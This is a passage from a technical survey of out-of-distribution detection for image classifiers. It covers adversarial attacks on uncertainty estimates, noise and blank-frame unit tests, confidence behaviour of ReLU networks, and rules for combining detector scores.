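Similar claims for other uncertainty methods have failed on re-examination. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty from MC dropout could detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. After correcting programming errors in the experiment, Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than chance and that epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Earlier papers had also reported 97% accuracy under attack for a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights. Feng and colleagues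 measured 2.2% with a correctly programmed attack.

Feng and colleagues then attacked OOD detection directly by altering only the OOD images to lower their total uncertainty. They tested four kinds of Bayesian network, including MC dropout. Half the test images were OOD, and every accepted OOD image counted as an error. They rejected increasing shares of the images, starting with the most uncertain, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged it over all rejection rates.

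A random ranking averages 50% on this measure. If every OOD image looks more certain than every ID image, accuracy at rejection rate r is (½ − r) / (1 − r) until no ID images remain, which averages

½ − ½ ln 2 ≈ 15.3%.

Feng and colleagues give 12.5% as the lower limit, but they get that figure by treating the curve as a straight line. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, house numbers as the OOD data and ε = 8/255, the average for MC dropout fell from 77.5% to 15.3%, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Random noise of similar size left the average at 78.2%, so the drop depended on the direction of the change, not its size. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method that works only for small networks, was more robust, but its average on handwritten digits still fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, slightly worse than chance.

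A weak attack would have given a very different impression. When Feng and colleagues tested attack detection with MC dropout on CIFAR-10, the same measure was 77.0% for one-step FGSM but 22.9% for a 40-step attack. Neither attack targeted uncertainty, but the 40-step attack made the network confident in its wrong answers as a side effect. This supports the explanation for why the density-and-confidence detector reversed its ranking. Targeting uncertainty as well lowered the figure only from 22.9% to 19.7%.

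An adversary can also damage uncertainty estimates without changing any predicted class. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that lowers the confidence of correct answers and raises that of wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. The attack worked against softmax confidence, MC dropout and deep ensembles on ImageNet, in some cases without access to the target network's weights. Under the paper's strongest attack on one network, about 20% of that network's most confident answers were wrong.

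Their attack needs the correct labels, which limits its use on a large scale. For an OOD image, the adversary knows that every answer is wrong, so it can raise the model's confidence without a label.

These results show that MC dropout and ordinary ensembles cannot be relied on as defences against a white-box adversary. They do not settle the claim for Prior Networks, because neither Feng and colleagues nor Galil and El-Yaniv tested those networks.

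### Attacking both parts of a combination

Adding an uncertainty score to a detector can make one kind of attack harder and another easier. Suppose a system accepts an image only if its Mahalanobis score and its ensemble confidence both pass their thresholds. An adversary who wants an out-of-distribution image accepted must find a single perturbation that makes both scores pass, while one who wants an in-distribution image rejected only has to make either score fail.

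For example, suppose a system accepts an image only when both scores pass, and an adversary can get 90% of OOD images past the first threshold and 80% past the second. At most 80% can pass both, and the figure could be much lower if the two scores require conflicting changes. But if the adversary can push 90% of ID images below the first threshold and 80% below the second, it can get at least 90% of them rejected. Lowering both thresholds to keep ID acceptance at 95% also removes some of the protection against OOD images. A system that accepts an image when either score passes makes it harder to get ID images rejected but easier to get OOD images accepted.

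Lorenz and colleagues warn that combining a detector with uncertainty estimation may give an adversary more to attack, but they did not measure this. The example supports their warning for ID images but not for OOD images at fixed thresholds.

The evidence is mixed on how often a single change can defeat both scores. A suitably tuned Mahalanobis score can often detect attacks on the predicted class. But Galil and El-Yaniv studied SelectiveNet, which has a separate output for deciding when to reject, and found that attacking its softmax confidence disrupted rejection more than attacking the rejection output did. Scores that share a network can therefore fail together even when the attack targets only one of them.

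Some tests come close to attacking a full combination. Chen and colleagues attacked a detector that merges Mahalanobis distances from several layers and lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.5% to 32.5%, but the merged parts are all the same kind of score. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues combined density with dropout uncertainty to detect attacked images. Kamoi and Kobayashi report that Carlini and Wagner later bypassed both kinds of score fairly easily, but they don't report whether a single perturbation defeated both at once. The strongest attack Feng and colleagues tried targets the predicted class and the uncertainty, but involves no dedicated OOD score.

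None of these experiments attacked both parts of a detector that combines a dedicated OOD score with ensemble or dropout uncertainty. A convincing test would attack the combined score and each part separately, with the same ε, and report the lowest AUROC. It would also report separate results for attacks on ID and OOD images, because a combination could become more robust to one kind of attack by becoming less robust to the other.

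## Noise and blank images as a test

A detector can fail even when nobody is trying to fool it. A covered lens produces black frames, overexposure produces white frames, and a faulty sensor may produce static or stripes. Any good detector should reject such images, since people recognise them at a glance and none of them shows a cat or a dog, but many detectors that do well on photographs accept them.

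### How researchers make the images

The two oldest sets consist of random pixels. For *uniform noise*, researchers draw each colour value of each pixel independently between 0 and 1. For *Gaussian noise*, they usually draw each value from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clip it to the range 0 to 1. Clipping sets about 62% of the values to exactly 0 or 1, so the image looks like static in saturated colours.

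Other papers use the name for quite different images. Bitterwolf and colleagues pick a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5 for each image, so the faintest are almost plain grey. Xia and Bouganis vary their noise even more. They set each image's standard deviation to the square of a draw from a standard normal distribution, so it is below 0.05 for about 18% of the images. They also generate the images as squares between 2 and 256 pixels wide and resize them all to 256, so the smallest become large, soft blobs.

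Alongside NINCO's photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 synthetic sets of 400 images each, which they call unit tests. The sets include several kinds of noise, blurred noise, black, white, random shades of grey, single random colours, stripes, and photographs with their pixels shuffled. A detector fails a test if its FPR@95 is above 10%, and the paper recommends reporting the number of failures separately from results on photographs. An average would hide failures, since a detector that accepts every black image and rejects all the other images has an average FPR@95 of only 5.9% over the 17 tests.

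The 400 black images differ in size and file format, but after resizing they are all the same input to the network. The result for black is therefore either 0% or 100%, and it counts as one observation. The same applies to white.

### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU networks, a common type, become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's logits are linear functions of the pixels plus constants. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and each region has one such set of functions.

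Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The inputs αx lie on a straight ray. A ray cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some α the ray stays in one region for good. From there on, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α v_k + c_k,

where v_k and c_k no longer change. The gap between the leading class and any other class j is then

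α (v_top − v_j) + (c_top − c_j),

which grows without limit unless the two slopes are exactly equal. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so MSP tends to 1. Suppose the cat logit is 0.3α + 1 and the dog logit is 0.1α + 2. The network is undecided at α = 5, but its confidence in "cat" is 88% at α = 15 and 99.3% at α = 30.

Along the same ray, the features also become linear in α, so the squared Mahalanobis distance from every class average grows with α² unless the features stop changing. Very far out, a distance score would therefore usually reject inputs that MSP accepts, which seems a good reason to combine the two.

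### Why this does not settle the case of real images

Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so an image whose brightest value is 0.8 can be scaled by an α of at most 1.25. The theorem applies only beyond some α, which may be far larger, so it does not determine the confidence for any image that a camera can produce. It also assumes a piecewise linear network, so it does not cover ConvNeXts or vision transformers. These networks divide their activations by the spread of those activations, which keeps the logits bounded for any input.

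Blank images are not even far from the training data in terms of pixel distance. For two photographs x and x′ drawn at random from any collection with average image x̄,

E‖x − x′‖² = 2 E‖x − x̄‖².

The average of many varied photographs is close to plain grey, so the squared distance from a typical training image to a grey frame is about half the squared distance to another training image. Rescaling the directions, as Mahalanobis distance does, doesn't change this ratio.

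Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a photograph but unrelated in random noise, so a distance measure that gives weight to unusual directions places noise very far from photographs. A detector can pass the noise test and fail the blank-image test, or the reverse, because noise varies more than a photograph does and a blank image varies less.

### Averaging over plausible weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig showed in 2020 that a Bayesian treatment of even the last layer keeps confidence along a ray below 1. Instead of one set of last-layer weights, they use a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, as in the Laplace approximation. With two classes, the gap between the logits then has a mean m and a variance v, and the averaged probability of the leading class is approximately

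1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8))).

Far along the ray, the features grow in proportion to α, and so do m and the standard deviation √v. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and so does the confidence.

If m is 0.2α and the standard deviation is 0.1α, confidence at α = 10 is 88% with a single set of weights and 84% with averaging. As α grows, the first approaches 100% and the second approaches 96%. Averaging therefore prevents complete certainty but does not bring confidence down to 50%, and a detector could easily accept an input with an MSP of 96%.

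An ordinary deep ensemble gets some of the same protection. Far along a ray, each ReLU network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the ensemble's average probability for a class is roughly the fraction of networks that predict it. If three of five networks predict "cat" and two predict "dog", their disagreement works as intended, lowering the average confidence to 60% and raising mutual information to 0.67 nats. But the networks are not guaranteed to disagree, and if all five predict "cat", the ensemble is as confident as any member.

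### A guarantee for whole regions

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, go further and make confidence fall to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. They combine a classifier with two density models, one for the training images and one for a large collection of outliers:

p(k | x) = [p_net(k | x) q_in(x) + λ q_out(x) / K] / [q_in(x) + λ q_out(x)].

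The formula returns the network's prediction when the ID density q_in is much larger than the outlier density q_out, and nearly equal class probabilities when q_out is much larger. The predicted class never changes. The formula in effect combines density and softmax confidence in the classifier's output.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians fitted to pixel values, and the guarantee requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every ID Gaussian. For two Gaussians with the same centre and widths σ and θ, the ratio of ID to outlier density is, apart from a constant factor,

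exp(−(d² / 2) × (1/σ² − 1/θ²)),

where d is the distance from the centre. With σ = 1 and θ = 2, the ratio is about 1 in 400 at a distance of 4 and less than 1 in 700,000 at a distance of 6. However confident the network becomes, its prediction eventually carries no weight.

The same densities limit the confidence throughout a ball around any chosen image. Let b be the highest ID density that the ball could contain divided by the lowest outlier density. Then no image in the ball can have a confidence above

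(1/K) × (1 + K b/λ) / (1 + b/λ).

With ten classes and b/λ = 0.01, the limit is 10.9%, barely above the 10% of a random guess.

Meinke and Hein used this bound to test other methods. They started from uniform noise images and chose a ball around each one in which their own model's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 1.1/K. Within each ball, they searched for the image that another detector scored as most in-distribution, taking repeated small steps, as in an adversarial attack. They tested classifiers for digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

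Most detectors gave the original noise low confidence but failed at the worst point nearby. By the paper's standard, a detector failed if the search found an image that the detector rated as more familiar than the median ID image. Mahalanobis distance, MC dropout and every other method except the paper's own failed on at least one dataset. A good result on random noise is weak evidence about the surrounding region, because random draws almost never land on the worst points.

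The guarantee of low confidence far from the training data may not cover blank images, because a grey image is close to the average training image. The upper bound on confidence within a ball around a grey image can still be calculated, but it is useful only if the outlier density there is much higher than the in-distribution density.

### Conflicting results on plain noise

Published results on noise disagree, even without a search for the worst point. *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that MSP accepted 99.6% of uniform noise images and 99.8% of Gaussian ones at the 95% threshold. AUROC was 89.1% and 88.1%, so again the AUROC was respectable but the threshold was almost useless. ODIN did hardly better, accepting 99.1% and 99.6%. It had done far better on Gaussian noise in Liang and colleagues' original tests, but they had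 tuned it on images from the same noise set.

The near-total failure at one threshold probably happens because uniform noise images look almost identical to a network. A 32-by-32 color image contains 3,072 random values, so average brightness stays close to 0.5 from image to image, with a standard deviation of only 0.005. Roughness varies similarly little. If the confidence scores are equally similar, nearly all the images fall on the same side of the threshold, and a slightly different network or threshold could turn a result near 100% into one near zero.

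Xia and Bouganis measured how much the result depends on the training run. The table gives FPR@95 on their noise set for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-200. The range covers two standard deviations on either side of the mean of five runs.

| Score | One network, mean | One network, range | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.1 | 56–87 | 71.3 |
| Entropy | 64.8 | 42–88 | 65.8 |
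| Energy | 38.4 | 15–62 | – |

On the iNaturalist photographs, the corresponding range for energy was less than two points either way. Comparing methods on noise with only one run each can therefore easily give the wrong winner. The energy score's advantage over MSP is probably too large to be due to chance, but the six-point difference between MSP and entropy is small compared with the variation between runs.

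Ensembling did not lower FPR@95 on noise for MSP or entropy, but it raised MSP's AUROC from 81.7% to 84.4%. Across all nine OOD sets, it lowered MSP's average FPR@95 by three points. The ensemble performed about as well on noise as an average single network, so a user at least avoids the risk of using a network from one of the worst training runs.

### Blank frames, stripes and 26 networks

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their unit tests on 26 ImageNet models. The table gives FPR@95 for three of them. The vision transformer and BiT-m, a large ResNet, were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the ConvNeXt was trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes. *Cosine* is the highest cosine similarity between an image's features and any class average, so it ignores the length of the feature vector. In the last column's images, every colour value is randomly 0 or 1.

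| Network | Score | Black | White | Greys | Horizontal stripes | Random 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |
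| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 |
| BiT-m | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 51.7 |
| BiT-m | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BiT-m | ViM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BiT-m | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the ConvNeXt, MSP rejected every blank frame and Mahalanobis distance accepted every one. The theorem about rays would suggest the opposite, that confidence fails and distance succeeds. On BiT-m, MSP failed 11 of the 17 tests and Mahalanobis distance failed none. MSP accepted 81% of the photographs with shuffled pixels, which keep their original colours but contain no shapes.

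The scores that could be combined clearly err on different inputs here, yet on the ConvNeXt, ViM inherited the failure of its feature-based part. On the vision transformer, ViM wrongly accepted every white frame, while the simpler MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance scores each rejected them all. ViM ranks images by their energy score minus the scaled residual, so the white frame's residual must have been small enough to make up for its low logits.

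ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 models, while cosine similarity did so on seven. Pretraining helped with some inputs but not others. With Mahalanobis distance, a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K rejected all the horizontal stripes but accepted every black, white and grey frame.

Results on photographs do not predict these failures. On a smaller ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM was the best of 11 scores on NINCO's photographs, with a mean FPR@95 of 37.4% compared with 54.7% for MSP, but ViM accepted every black, white and grey frame. Conversely, on BiT-s, a version of the large ResNet without ImageNet-21K pretraining, Mahalanobis distance rejected every image in all 17 tests but accepted 83.5% of NINCO's photographs, while MSP accepted 78.8%.

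Passing this test is weak evidence that a detector is good, because a rule that measures only how much neighbouring pixels differ would reject both constant frames and random noise without any knowledge of classes. Failing is more informative, especially on black frames, because the detector would miss a fault that is likely to happen in use.

### How a distance can accept a blank frame

One possible explanation is that a Mahalanobis detector rejects images that are too far from the training data, but never those that are too close. In many dimensions, real images are not close to their class average, because they deviate a little in every direction. If a network has 1,024 features that follow the Gaussian model exactly, the squared distance of an ID image from its class average is about 1,024, and the 95% threshold is about 1,100. An image that deviates only half as much in each direction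 has a squared distance of 256. The detector scores it as more familiar than real images, although almost none of them would be that close.

A blank frame contains no edges or textures, so its features may deviate unusually little. The results for cosine similarity show that the ConvNeXt's features distinguish blank frames from photographs, and that the fault lies in how the distance uses them. But these results also fit Müller and Hein's explanation for other networks, that images with short feature vectors look familiar whatever they show. The unit tests do not distinguish between the two explanations.

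Generative models, which learn the distribution of images directly, have a similar problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) describe repeated findings that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign a higher likelihood to house numbers and handwritten digits than to CIFAR-10 images. Earlier researchers linked high likelihood to visual simplicity. One earlier remedy, typicality, rejects images whose likelihood is too low or too high.

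Bomatter and colleagues use a *continuous normalising flow*, a model that turns random noise into images through smooth, reversible steps. Their detector runs the steps backwards, turning an image into a list of numbers (3,072 for a CIFAR-sized image). The numbers should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve if the image is ID, and show some visible pattern if it is OOD.

The detector measures two departures from randomness. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the numbers with a bell curve. The other statistic measures repeating patterns. To compute it, the detector splits the list into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their strengths by the mean. This statistic has an expected value of 1 for pure noise and rises when a few frequencies dominate. The detector then ranks each statistic against its values for ID images and keeps the more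 suspicious of the two ranks.

This design avoids likelihood's general bias toward simple images, and it controls the false alarm rate using only ID images. But it still has trouble with images that have constant backgrounds. A blank frame is all constant background, so the method needs to be tested on blank frames before anyone relies on it to detect a covered lens.

### Rules that let one score veto another

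The merging rule strongly affects whether a combination inherits a failure. Suppose a black frame has an MSP p-value of 0.01, which is very suspicious, and a Mahalanobis p-value of 0.99, which is not suspicious. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.056 and accepts the frame at a 5% threshold. The Bonferroni rule doubles the smaller p-value to get 0.02 and rejects it. Bonferroni did worse than averaging in the language-model tests, but on blank frames it would keep one score from cancelling another's correct detection. Keeping the more suspicious of two ranks, as Bomatter and colleagues do, has the same advantage.

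SIRC also limits the effect of an unusually small residual, which barely lowers the MSP required to accept an image. It would therefore still reject a white frame that the classifier labels with low confidence. But it cannot reject a striped image if the MSP is close to 1 and the residual is ordinary.

A few experiments have tested combined detectors on noise. In the selective-classification tests, ViM and SIRC with the residual both rejected nearly all the noise images. A detector that rejects noise may still accept blank images, as ViM does on many networks.

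Fan and colleagues instead combine scores and features with a linear regression. They fit it to a batch of test images to predict each image's detection score from its features, then use the predicted score in place of the original. An image whose features resemble those of low-scoring images then gets a low score, even if its original score was mistakenly high. This lowered FPR@95 on uniform noise from 99.6% to 0.01% with MSP as the original score, and from 99.1% to 7.1% with ODIN.

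This shows that the features contained enough information to separate noise from photographs. But the regression learns from the test batch, which must contain enough ID images. In other experiments with CIFAR classifiers, Fan and colleagues found that the regression made detection worse when the share of ID images was too small. A camera with a covered lens sends only black frames, so the method may be least reliable when every image is faulty.

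None of these experiments combines a feature-based score with the disagreement of an ensemble or MC dropout. The unit tests would be an easy way to try this, since each needs only 400 images and no labels. For each network, researchers could compare a sum of the two scores, Fisher's method, and a rule that rejects an image when either score flags it, keeping the total false-alarm rate on ID images at 5%. They would need several independently trained ensembles, because a single ensemble could pass or fail the noise tests by luck.
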